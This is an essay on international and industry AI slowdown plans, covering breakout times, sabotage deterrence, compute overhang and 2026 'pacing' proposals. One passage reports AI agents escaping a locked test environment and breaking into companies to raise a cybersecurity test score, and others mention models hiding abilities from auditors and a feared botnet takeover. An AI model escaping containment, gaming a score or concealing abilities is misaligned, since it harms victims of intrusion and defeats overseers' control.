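Alexander reports that a secret project using the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is the breakout time that matters most for the plan, and at first sight it seems much too long. A reader of the plan's announcement pointed out that the halt begins in 2030, only about a year before a racing developer would have reached superintelligence. Yet the reader calculated that in the branch of the story where China cheats, the secret project would not get there until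 around 2044.

The AI Futures Project replied that compute largely determines how fast AI research goes. Its secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of 200 million in the world, about half of which go to AI research. According to Forethought, the project also estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Since 5 is roughly 10 to the power of 0.7, the time a secret project needs is:

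years needed = years of work left × (leader's compute / secret project's compute)^0.7

Suppose a leading company with 20 million H100s, a fifth of the world's research compute, would have finished in one year. A secret project with 500,000 H100s, a fortieth as many, would need about 13 years, which matches the published estimate.

The answer changes a lot if the secret project has more chips, or if it learns better methods from legal developers. The table applies the same formula to three sizes of project. In the last two columns, 67% of legal developers' progress in methods leaks to the secret project and makes its chips more effective each year. The 67% is the paper's guess for how much would leak under total research transparency.

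| Secret project's chips (share of the world's total) | No leaks | Leaks, with methods improving 1.3 times a year | Leaks, with methods improving 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (0.05%) | 41 years | 15 years | 6 years |
| 500,000 (0.25%) | 13 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 3 million (1.5%) | 3.8 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |

This rough calculation, which is less detailed than the AI Futures Project's own model, suggests that a decade is plausible for a project with 500,000 chips and slow progress in methods, but not for one that has collected all the world's missing chips. If the halt began when the leaders had only six months of work left, every figure in the "no leaks" column would be half as large.

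Hidden chips also wear out, and a project that replaces them risks being caught again. But an efficient algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would make the table irrelevant, and new hardware might too. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog expects analogue chips, which could be at least a million times as efficient as today's, to start spreading between 2030 and 2035. That is speculative, but regulators would have to watch for such chips because records of today's AI chips would not cover them.

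A long breakout time also gives inspectors more time to find a secret project. If they have a 20% chance of finding it each year, it has about a 41% chance of staying hidden for four years, but only about a 5% chance for 13 years. The authors estimate a less than 10% chance that their hypothetical Chinese project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win, and conclude that China wouldn't find it worth trying.

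That conclusion depends on how much the cheat could gain or lose. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of winning and a 50% chance of getting caught. Cheating is worthwhile if victory is worth more than five times what the cheat would lose by getting caught. A government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world might well value victory that highly. It would be less tempted if it also feared losing control of its own AI, or if the penalty were very large.

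Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China could benefit from cheating even if it never won, because the deal would slow the United States. But the deal would do that even if China complied, and a secret project would put that benefit at risk, since the American government would probably start racing again if it discovered the project.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could respond to cheating with sanctions or by cutting off the supply of chips. Neither would stop a project that already had enough chips and needed only a few more months. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a more forceful deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, using anything from covert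 cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to try. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation.

MAIM needs no treaty, and its proponents think it already describes the situation of the leading powers. Some evidence suggests that sabotage would be easy. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which found that relatively cheap attacks could disable top American AI data centres for months. The report also warned that spies could steal the models inside. A state that kept a copy of its model somewhere safe could start again after repairing or replacing its chips.

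How reliable would sabotage have to be? Let W be what a state gains by winning, K what it loses if rivals wreck its project, and s the chance that they succeed. Making the attempt is worth (1 − s)W − sK on average, so sabotage deters it when:

s > W / (W + K)

To deter cheating, sabotage has to succeed more than half the time if winning is worth as much to the cheater as losing the project would cost, and more than 90% of the time if winning is worth nine times as much. Attacks that only delay a project for a few months would have to succeed repeatedly.

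Critics of this kind of deterrence object that nobody knows where the red line is. A state could see a very large training run, a secret military project or the automation of AI research as a bid for dominance. AI already does a good deal of the research at Anthropic, so if automating research crosses the line, a strict reading would already give other countries grounds for an attack. A state that can't tell what its rivals will tolerate may cross the line by accident, or keep testing how far it can go.

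Sabotage could also start a war. The victim might not believe that an attack on its most valuable industry was meant only to slow its AI, and it might have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states tell each other in advance which responses to expect, from spying to physical strikes, and build large data centres far from cities. These steps would make misunderstandings less likely and save lives, but a state would still be attacking a rival's territory based on its own intelligence reports.

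Those reports may also come too late. A training run takes months and uses a lot of power, but AI systems could improve themselves inside an existing data centre without any change visible from outside. Inspectors would help detect this, and a treaty with numerical limits would make the red line much clearer. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one.

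### Plan A's version

Plan A makes this kind of deterrence part of the treaty, under the name "mutually assured compute destruction". Hendrycks complained in the comments on the announcement that the plan had left out MAIM, which he considers the more general idea. The AI Futures Project apologised and promised to add a citation.

Each side would put its new data centres within the other's reach and use chips that ran only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China detected an American violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. Each country would keep a protected reserve about the size of its stocks before the deal, so both would be roughly where they started.

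This answers some of the objections to MAIM. Governments would agree in advance on what counts as a violation, inspectors would supply the evidence, and the targets would be outside the territory of either power. But Forethought sees serious problems with detecting a violation and destroying the chips in time, and with choosing to destroy them at all.

As the stock of chips grows, countries would have to detect and stop violations faster. Forethought calculates that an intelligence explosion that would take a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks by 2033 and less than a day by 2040. If inspectors took three days to confirm a violation in 2040, superintelligence might exist before they finished. Even if the response were faster, the cheating country might already have copied its model weights and new methods to another site. It could also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism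 and send troops to guard its data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each country's military away from that country's data centres, even those on its own soil.

A third power would make cheating harder to deter. If Europe caught up with the leaders, it might put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy part of Europe's compute if Europe cheated, but China might join Europe in cheating instead.

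Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, a country holds back from attacking because it expects retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. The plan also keeps each side's chip factories and robots within the other's reach, so that a cheat can't quickly rebuild. Retaliation could therefore destroy much of the physical economy on both sides. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax export controls, and companies would lobby far harder against this plan.

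Retaliation might not help China catch up. In Plan A's 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%, but China holds only about 8% of the protected reserves and the United States about 80%. After mutual destruction, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. It would have reason to retaliate only if it thought that a fast intelligence explosion endangered everyone, including whoever started it. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a threat deters only if the players believe that carrying it out would be better than backing down, and future leaders may not share the fears of those who signed the agreement.

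One way to make the threat believable is to take the decision away from people. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically if they detected a violation. That would remove the delay and much of the political pressure, but mistakes would be disastrous. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year means a nearly 10% chance of at least one over ten years.

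Withholding the "continue" messages is a much better response to uncertain evidence, because a government can start sending them again. Halting a rival's chips for two days while inspectors investigate would be costly, but nobody would have to rebuild a factory afterwards. Leaders are also more likely to carry out a threat they can reverse. The technology for halting chips this way may not be ready when the deal begins. Until it is, Astral Codex Ten suggests, governments could use cruder kill switches or make sure that data centres are easy to stop in some other way.

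### Intentions and ideas

Even perfect monitoring of chips would not reveal what a government plans to do next. Two countries with the same number of chips in the same kinds of data centres look alike to inspectors, even if only one of them intends to keep complying. Inspectors also cannot see whether a researcher has thought of a better algorithm, and the experiment that confirms it may be small enough to run on unmonitored chips.

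Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research. These could work quite well against a large project. If 200 people knew about it and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87%. But people who might go to prison for talking are less likely to talk, and a government can choose staff who believe in the project. A researcher working alone may have no colleagues who could report the work.

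The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about the long run. It expects that by 2040 lie detectors and better ways to audit AI without exposing private data would make both governments very confident that no secret project existed. Reliable lie detectors would make cheating much easier to detect, because officials could be asked about hidden sites. But they don't exist yet, and a leader who sincerely intends to comply could pass the test and cheat five years later.

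The AI systems' intentions are also hard to inspect. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points to research that Anthropic published in July 2026, in which researchers could read less than a tenth of a model's activity. An auditor who relied on the readable part could miss an ability that the developer, or the model, wanted to hide.

Governments can make hidden intentions matter less by lengthening the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a dangerous AI after deciding to break the agreement. If the breakout time were three years rather than a week, rivals could wait for signs of cheating instead of having to guess what the country intended.

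## Would a slowdown last a decade or more?

A long breakout time at the start of an agreement may not last. Unless the agreement also limits chips and research, factories will keep making chips and researchers will keep finding better methods. A government that breaks the deal in the tenth year can then move much faster than one that breaks it in the first. The leaders who made the deal will also leave office over time, and those who remain may disagree about how quickly to proceed.

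### How an overhang builds up

Suppose an agreement forbids training a model on more than 100,000 chips, and one company owns exactly that many. It keeps buying chips to serve its customers, doubling its total every year. After ten years it owns 1,024 times as many, or about 102 million, but may still train on only 100,000. If the agreement then collapses, its next training run can be about a thousand times as large as its last. Without the agreement, its training runs would have taken ten years to grow to that size, and people could have studied the models trained along the way.

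Slower growth in chips makes a large difference. If stocks grow by a share g each year for t years, a defector can scale up by a factor of (1 + g)ᵗ:

| Yearly growth in chips | Jump after 5 years | Jump after 10 years | Jump after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 6 times | 95 times |
| 40% | 5 times | 29 times | 4,500 times |
| 100% | 32 times | 1,024 times | 34 million times |

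Nobody could sustain yearly doubling for 25 years, but even growth of 20% a year would leave a large overhang by then.

A ban on training new models doesn't solve this problem by itself. Plan S, the full shutdown, would let companies keep building data centres for existing models. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement warns that if factories and chip designs kept improving for decades, the takeoff after the shutdown could be so fast that the world would have been better off without the shutdown. The commenter would reduce the number of chips and factories and ban research into more efficient chips. Another commenter expects academics to keep working in private during a pause and to publish years of results when it ends.

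### The "dry tinder" objection

Plan A deliberately builds up an enormous overhang, which is Forethought's main criticism of it. In the story, the world's stock of chips grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and by roughly 25–100% a year after that. Forethought calculates that this gives about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. If so, an explosion would be 5² = 25 times as fast by 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times as fast by 2040. At the 2040 speed, a year's progress would take about 14 hours.

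Unused methods would also accumulate, because governments would forbid the use of some that researchers had published. A defector could adopt all of them at once. More companies and countries would acquire the necessary chips during the 2030s, so more of them could start an intelligence explosion.

The overhang also makes the slowdown harder to sustain. A government that suspects a rival of preparing an intelligence explosion would have perhaps a week before it lost for good, so it might start its own first. In the stag hunt, this makes it worse to be the only one waiting, so each side needs more confidence that the other will keep waiting too.

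Forethought accepts that the extra danger matters little if an unrestrained race would almost certainly kill everyone anyway. The objection is strongest if the danger without Plan A is low. Suppose that without Plan A, a chip shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction would be only 10%. Plan A would remove the shortage, and if the deal then collapsed, the world would face an explosion it would otherwise have avoided.

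One reader of the essay doubts that a year could shrink to a day, because some steps, such as waiting a week for an experiment's result, take the same time however many chips a developer has. If such waiting made up 5% of the year, or about 18 days, speeding up everything else 600 times would leave an explosion of about 19 days instead of 14 hours. The AI Futures Project's estimate already allows for some of this, since ten times the chips give only five times the speed, but Forethought extends that estimate over a 10,000-fold increase in chips, far beyond anything researchers have observed. Inspectors who need three days to confirm a violation could still stop a 19-day explosion, but not a 14-hour one.

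*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, argues that the danger depends less on the speed of the explosion than on how well people understand AI alignment, meaning how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, when it begins. If researchers learn steadily during the slowdown, a fast explosion in 2040 might be safer than a slow one in 2030. The review adds that people and AIs would have some influence over the speed. This is reassuring if the deal ends in an orderly way, but a government that cheats to win has a strong reason to go as fast as it can, and may skip the precautions that others have learned.

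Plan A relies mainly on the threat to destroy the data centres of any party that cheats, which would be difficult to carry out. One co-author agrees that the overhang could easily make a failed slowdown more dangerous than no slowdown at all, and so thinks it essential to prepare in advance to destroy the chips.

### Should chips or methods advance?

The authors accept this danger because they want AI to keep improving during the slowdown, and they think adding chips is a safer way to improve it than developing better methods, which can leak to secret projects. Plentiful chips also let developers build AI in safer but less efficient ways. Safety researchers call the extra resources this takes a "safety tax". For example, governments could ban AI that reasons in strings of numbers, and developers could make up for the lost ability with larger models that reason in readable words.

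Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments would stop the construction of data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better methods. That would leave much less of an overhang, so a collapse of the deal would be less dangerous and governments would find it easier to pause again. Forethought concedes that the resulting AI might be harder to understand and secret projects could copy the methods. It suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale, and designing chips and software together so that the best software runs badly on anyone else's chips.

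Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but gives a reason to begin with methods rather than chips. If the methods proved too dangerous, governments could build more chips, although that would take a while. If governments began with chips and then found that they couldn't reliably detect or stop violations, they would have to persuade owners to destroy very valuable data centres and factories.

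This argument leaves out part of the downside, because a method that leaked during the first few years would still be available to secret projects after governments changed course. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, one reader of the essay thinks progress in methods is much less predictable, because somebody might invent a new kind of AI that learns from far fewer examples. The reader also expects the two governments to struggle to agree on which research to allow, and asks whether it would make sense to slow chip production too. Slowing both would leave the smallest overhang, but AI would improve less and bring fewer economic benefits to make the slowdown popular.

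Forethought also worries that Plan A would help China catch up. China would gain access to all published methods and nearly match America's compute, so it would be in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed without either side destroying the other's data centres. An American president who expected this might prefer to leave the deal early, while the United States was still well ahead.

### Ten years or more than 25?

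How long a slowdown should last depends partly on how long an agreement can survive. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that, in Plan A's own analysis, its agreement has roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. One Plan A author estimates the risk at 35–40% within the first five years, with wide uncertainty, and thinks collapse and impairment contribute about equally.

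These figures imply that such deals are most likely to fail in their early years. If 37.5% fail within five years and 48% within ten, 62.5% last five years and 52% last ten. A deal that has lasted five years therefore has only about a 17% chance of failing in the next five. If the failure rate stayed at that lower level after year five, a new deal would have about a 30% chance of lasting 25 years. The estimates are guesses about an agreement without close precedents, but they suggest that a plan shouldn't depend on 25 uninterrupted years.

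In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander concludes that people should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two, given the risks of collapse, secret projects and cheaper training. Waiting also prolongs exposure to other dangers that AI might help to remove. The danger from AI falls as safety research advances, but these other dangers add up each year, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. Alexander thinks this consideration alone would allow a somewhat longer slowdown than the first three risks would, but still decades, not centuries.

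Some people close to the project would rather wait longer. One commenter who worked on Plan A for months would prefer either a shutdown aiming for more than 25 years or the version with tight limits on chips, which might provide 15 to 30 years. The commenter who proposed dismantling the chip industry would be content to wait a century. That commenter hopes that by 2126 the great powers could be as friendly as France and Germany are now, which would make resuming AI development much safer.

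Another reader wants time to make people more intelligent, perhaps through genetic selection or engineering, so that wiser people can decide what to do about superintelligence. Kokotajlo is doubtful, replying that substantially raising everyone's intelligence would take at least 40 years even if everything moved extremely quickly, and that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent. He thinks better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors, and a rule that developers must prove their AI safe could also prepare the world, without waiting for a new generation.

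A long wait appeals mainly to people who think alignment is very hard, such as Nate Soares of MIRI. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects people who study alignment with AI's help to reach wrong answers, and thinks the right answer is probably to back away from anything like today's methods. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown.

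### What people do with the time

One of the Plan A authors argues that the length of a slowdown is a poor measure of its value, and gives these personal estimates of the chance of a great future:

| Course | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A well-run ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A | 95% |
| A crude ten-year slowdown that caps compute, with no exception for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

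The first two courses take equally long, but the author sees a large difference between them, mainly because solving alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. A well-run slowdown would let AI become capable enough to do much of that research while people could still control it. A crude cap on compute might keep AI at a level where it would help much less.

The research also has to concern the right kind of AI. If researchers had spent ten years on safety before the Transformer existed, they would have had to discard much of what they learned. The author therefore thinks that five years at the right level of AI ability, with developers accepting a large safety tax, could reduce the risk far more than ten years at a low level. A premature slowdown could even do harm, by using up public support and the leaders' advantage before the extra time was much use.

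These estimates are one person's judgement, and the 95% appears to assume that the plan runs its full course. The same author gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading within ten years. If a breakdown left the world with the 20% chance of a great future it would have had without the plan, the overall chance would be about 58% (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%). If every breakdown ended in disaster, it would be about 48%. Both figures are well above 20%, so on these estimates the plan is worth trying even if it often fails.

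But the comparison depends on getting reliable safety research from AIs that nobody yet fully trusts. If Soares is right that such research will mislead people, the well-run slowdown loses most of its advantage over the crude one. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A is also hard to reconcile with the 95% figure, unless he is allowing for more to go wrong with the deal.

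### Who decides how far the ceiling rises?

A well-run slowdown would require two rival governments to make many good decisions together. *AI 2040* describes one possible dispute. In 2031, a Chinese company finds promising signs of a way for AI to keep learning while it works. This would be very valuable, but regulators test models before release, and those tests would mean little if a model could gain new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American ones want a ban. The dispute reaches the American president and Xi Jinping, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

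*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes. In the story, governments ban what most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The essay compares this unfavourably with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system exists so that the stronger country doesn't simply get its way. Two governments that had given each other the means to wreck their economies would want to know what steps must come before either uses them. The essay suggests that the plan could otherwise lead to regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

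It also suggests that the omission is probably deliberate, because a procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. The two can deadlock if only they vote, but if other countries can break the tie, either power might be outvoted on a matter of survival.

One of the plan's authors, from the AI Futures Project, replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author argued that published research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each case, and offered to adopt a better system if someone proposed one. Another author sees an advantage in leaving decisions to national regulators, because nobody has to trust a single world regulator. If all research is public, each country can see the other's rules and negotiate until they match.

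The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself make governments reluctant to sign. They would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one from their greatest rival. China might trigger the mutual destruction because its economy depended less on AI chips, or an unstable American president might do so for no good reason. Nuclear deterrence benefits from radar that can detect incoming missiles, but experts would have to judge whether a new training method is a step towards an intelligence explosion, and they often disagree.

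The reply is right that an imperfect deal could be better than a race. But the choice of what happens when the two sides can't agree would largely determine the pace:

| Rule | Who prevails in a disagreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling rises only if both agree | The more cautious government | The other may lose patience and leave |
| The ceiling rises on schedule unless both agree to stop | The less cautious government | One side's evidence of danger can't stop it |
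| Other countries break the tie | Whichever side they support | Neither power may accept being outvoted |
| No rule | The government with more bargaining power | Any dispute can become a crisis |

The top rule has the safest default for a slowdown meant to prevent disaster, because a deadlock leaves AI where it is. But it can't hold back an impatient government forever. Suppose that government counts each year of delay as a loss of 5 points, on whatever scale it uses, and ending the deal as a loss of 30. It would tolerate at most six years of deadlock. A government that thought it could win a race would count ending the deal as a smaller loss and leave sooner.

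Limits on robots may be even harder to set than limits on AI. *Plan A by AI 2040* finds no obvious formula that both China and the United States would consider fair. China has more robots, so a limit per person would reduce its lead, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. The governments would also have to define what counts as a robot. Within the United States, Democrats might want strict limits to protect jobs, and Republicans might want looser ones to create wealth. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two so that arguments over them don't delay it.

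### New governments

Even if the original leaders settle every dispute, they won't stay in power for the whole slowdown. A deal that began in 2029 and ended in late 2040 would have to survive American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and one that lasted 25 years would have to survive six. If each election had a 10% chance of producing a president who abandoned the deal, the deal would have an 81% chance of surviving two elections and a 53% chance of surviving six. China holds no such elections, but Xi is 73 and would turn 87 in 2040, so a new leader may well have to decide whether to keep Xi's promises.

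A new leader can weaken the deal without leaving it. After ten years without a serious incident, a president might wonder whether the danger was ever real. Forethought worries that a government unsure of the danger might take several days to decide whether to destroy a cheat's data centres, which could be too long if the overhang is large.

Domestic law could make the deal last longer, since a president who wanted to abandon the slowdown might have to persuade Congress to repeal a law as well as break a promise to China. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo said he regretted how little serious American regulation the story contains before the deal with China. He thinks domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make the deal more likely.

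The deal might also become easier to keep. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that AI will get much better at enforcing agreements. This would help with an old problem between great powers, which is that a rising country can't guarantee how it will behave once it is stronger. The review gives a 70% chance that reliable lie detectors will arrive in time to help. It also predicts that a full shutdown would be less politically stable than Plan A, because the economy would grow more slowly, leaving less money to share with citizens.

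### How should a slowdown end?

A fixed end date would be simple, but cooperation could unravel before it arrived, as in a repeated game with a known last round. Scher and colleagues and Plan A instead propose continuing the slowdown until developers can proceed safely. Governments would then have to agree on how much evidence of safety is enough, and the side that expected to gain most from superintelligence might be satisfied first.

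The parties to a slowdown might never agree on how to end it, and it might then end by defection. Kokotajlo describes such a scenario in reply to the proposal for dismantling the chip industry. By 2040, people have adapted to life with few computers, and negotiations about how to resume AI development safely are dragging on without result. Meanwhile, a secret project has been improving its methods since 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research.

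Under Plan A's handover, trustworthy human-level AIs get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Alexander argues that this would remove most of the reasons to hurry, because those AIs could prevent wars and keep the deal from collapsing. If they needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence would be safe, people could let them take that long. In the story, superintelligence follows soon after the handover mainly to keep the narrative moving. Mowshowitz reports that the authors would prefer a slower handover than the one they describe, and that he and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped to critique the plan, would too.

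The overhang would remain after the handover, and Forethought worries that it could destabilise relations among AIs as well as among people. Trustworthy AIs might be able to enforce a ban on dangerous methods indefinitely, but nobody knows.

Governments could also release an overhang gradually. If available compute had grown a thousandfold while training stayed capped, they could let training runs grow fourfold a year for five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Researchers could study each generation of AI before anyone trained the next, and stop if it behaved badly. But each year the remaining overhang would still tempt someone to skip the rest of the schedule, so inspections would have to continue until it was gone. The commenter who would ban research into more efficient chips suggests it would be safer to reduce the number of chips in the world during a long shutdown and then restart with far less compute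 than today, so that even a defector couldn't move very fast.

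## Could companies or allied democracies slow down on their own?

Most of the plans above start with a deal between the United States and China. It might be easier for the leading American developers to slow down together, or for one of them to slow down alone, without waiting for China. In 2026 the heads of four of the five largest American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, spoke in favour of a slower pace. Their companies' later actions are the best available test of whether partial agreement is enough.

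### From an option to pause to a call to slow down

Anthropic moved first, asking the leading developers on 4 June to prepare a coordinated way to pause. Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who runs its research institute, wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. They wanted a system that would let each developer verify that its rivals had stopped, so that nobody could use the slowdown to get ahead. They did not offer to pause alone, because that could let the least cautious developers catch up.

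OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, arguing that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single company or interest group should decide how fast AI advances. The two positions are easier to combine than they sound. Rivals that don't trust each other need to know both who would build the mechanisms for a slowdown, which was Anthropic's main concern, and who would have the authority to use them, which was OpenAI's.

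Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had a simpler idea, which Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June. The developer with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but would give everyone else access to it. Howard reasons that the frontier then can't advance, by definition, but that isn't quite right, since the second-placed developer could use the leader's model to overtake it. The rule would then bind the new leader. The frontier would still move, though probably in smaller steps and with more companies close to it. Howard wasn't recommending a slowdown, and would rather make self-improving AI available to as many people as possible. Howard's point was that Anthropic could do this immediately if it believed its own warnings.

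In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

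A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Clark later put the number at about 1,337 and noted that staff of smaller developers, such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, had also signed.

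The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but it did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one. The signatories, who are in this prisoner's dilemma themselves, also wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one developer from slowing alone.

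Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying he now wanted companies to slow down. A few days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. One of Amodei's reasons was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the other was the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within six to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

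Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show these problems, so extra time would now be useful.

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with the idea within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented and Washington called it a hoax, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

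Companies give up little by agreeing in this way, and what they would gain from a slowdown depends on their position. SpaceXAI has the least compute of the five, so a general slowdown would keep rivals with more compute from pulling further ahead. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race and could lose sales if its customers slowed down. Musk and Huang may well believe what they say, but each man's position also suits his company.

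### Amodei's three steps

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm it. He does not mean that companies should stop training models. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

The first step is to place outside evaluators inside every frontier developer. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to this step whatever others did. Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

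Fudenberg and Koh's model requires each company to see what the other is doing soon enough to respond. Evaluators could make this possible, but they would have to be free to tell the other companies what they found. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report this autumn, for example, would have kept a rival from checking much of it. An evaluator could avoid this problem by reporting only whether a company had kept to a limit, but the companies would first have to agree on one.

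Under the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. Every model at the very frontier in recent years has been American, so the step mostly concerns a handful of companies and the US government. Allied democracies matter mainly because they make the chips and the chipmaking machines.

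The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. ABC News describes three levels, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests for cyber and biological risks before a model's release, possibly run through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

A government could accept the first level and refuse the third, so this step doesn't require agreement on every level at once. However, only the third level would directly slow the takeoff.

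On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned much of this into an outline for American law. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, as well as when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers could block both training and release. Evaluators inside companies would become compulsory. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. If a model's abilities passed certain thresholds, its developer could not train or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security.

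### How much would a speed limit cost?

Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Each side could do less damage but could still deter the other.

Suppose that AI would let two countries make five years of progress, at the old human pace, every calendar year, and they agree to limit themselves to two. If the leader starts one year of progress ahead, it stays one year ahead while both comply. The next five years of progress take 30 months instead of 12, which gives researchers another year and a half to study what they are building. The leader gives up only the chance to widen its lead. But if it would have made five years of progress a year while its rival made four, its lead would have grown by a year of progress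 annually, so a country with many more chips gives up more than the slogan suggests.

A tighter limit provides more time but is harder to keep stable, because it makes cheating more rewarding. If the rival secretly returned to full speed, it would gain three years of progress on the leader each year and catch up in four months. Under a limit of four years' progress a year, catching up would take a year, but the slowdown would provide only three extra months (15 months instead of 12).

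Anthropic's version of the limit is a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, though safety and security researchers may use it. The rule resembles Howard's suggestion, except that it expires. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the law (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026) and says that Anthropic may lengthen its own period.

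How much such a wait slows progress depends on how useful the new model is. Let W be the length of the wait in days, and suppose that research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During the wait, researchers carry on with the old model and get W/k days' worth of work done, so the delay is:

days lost = W × (1 − 1/k)

| Waiting period | New model speeds research up 1.2 times | 2 times | 5 times | Most generations possible in a year |
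|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days lost | 7 days | 11 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 48 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 72 days | 4 |

If each new model is slightly better at research than the last, a 14-day wait delays progress by only about two days. The wait matters more as an intelligence explosion gets closer, because it sets a minimum time between generations. Amodei wants to keep self-improvement from running out of control, and a rule that has little effect until it is needed makes sense for that purpose. But the rule would allow 26 generations a year, which would leave people very little time to examine each one. Four to six a year seems much safer.

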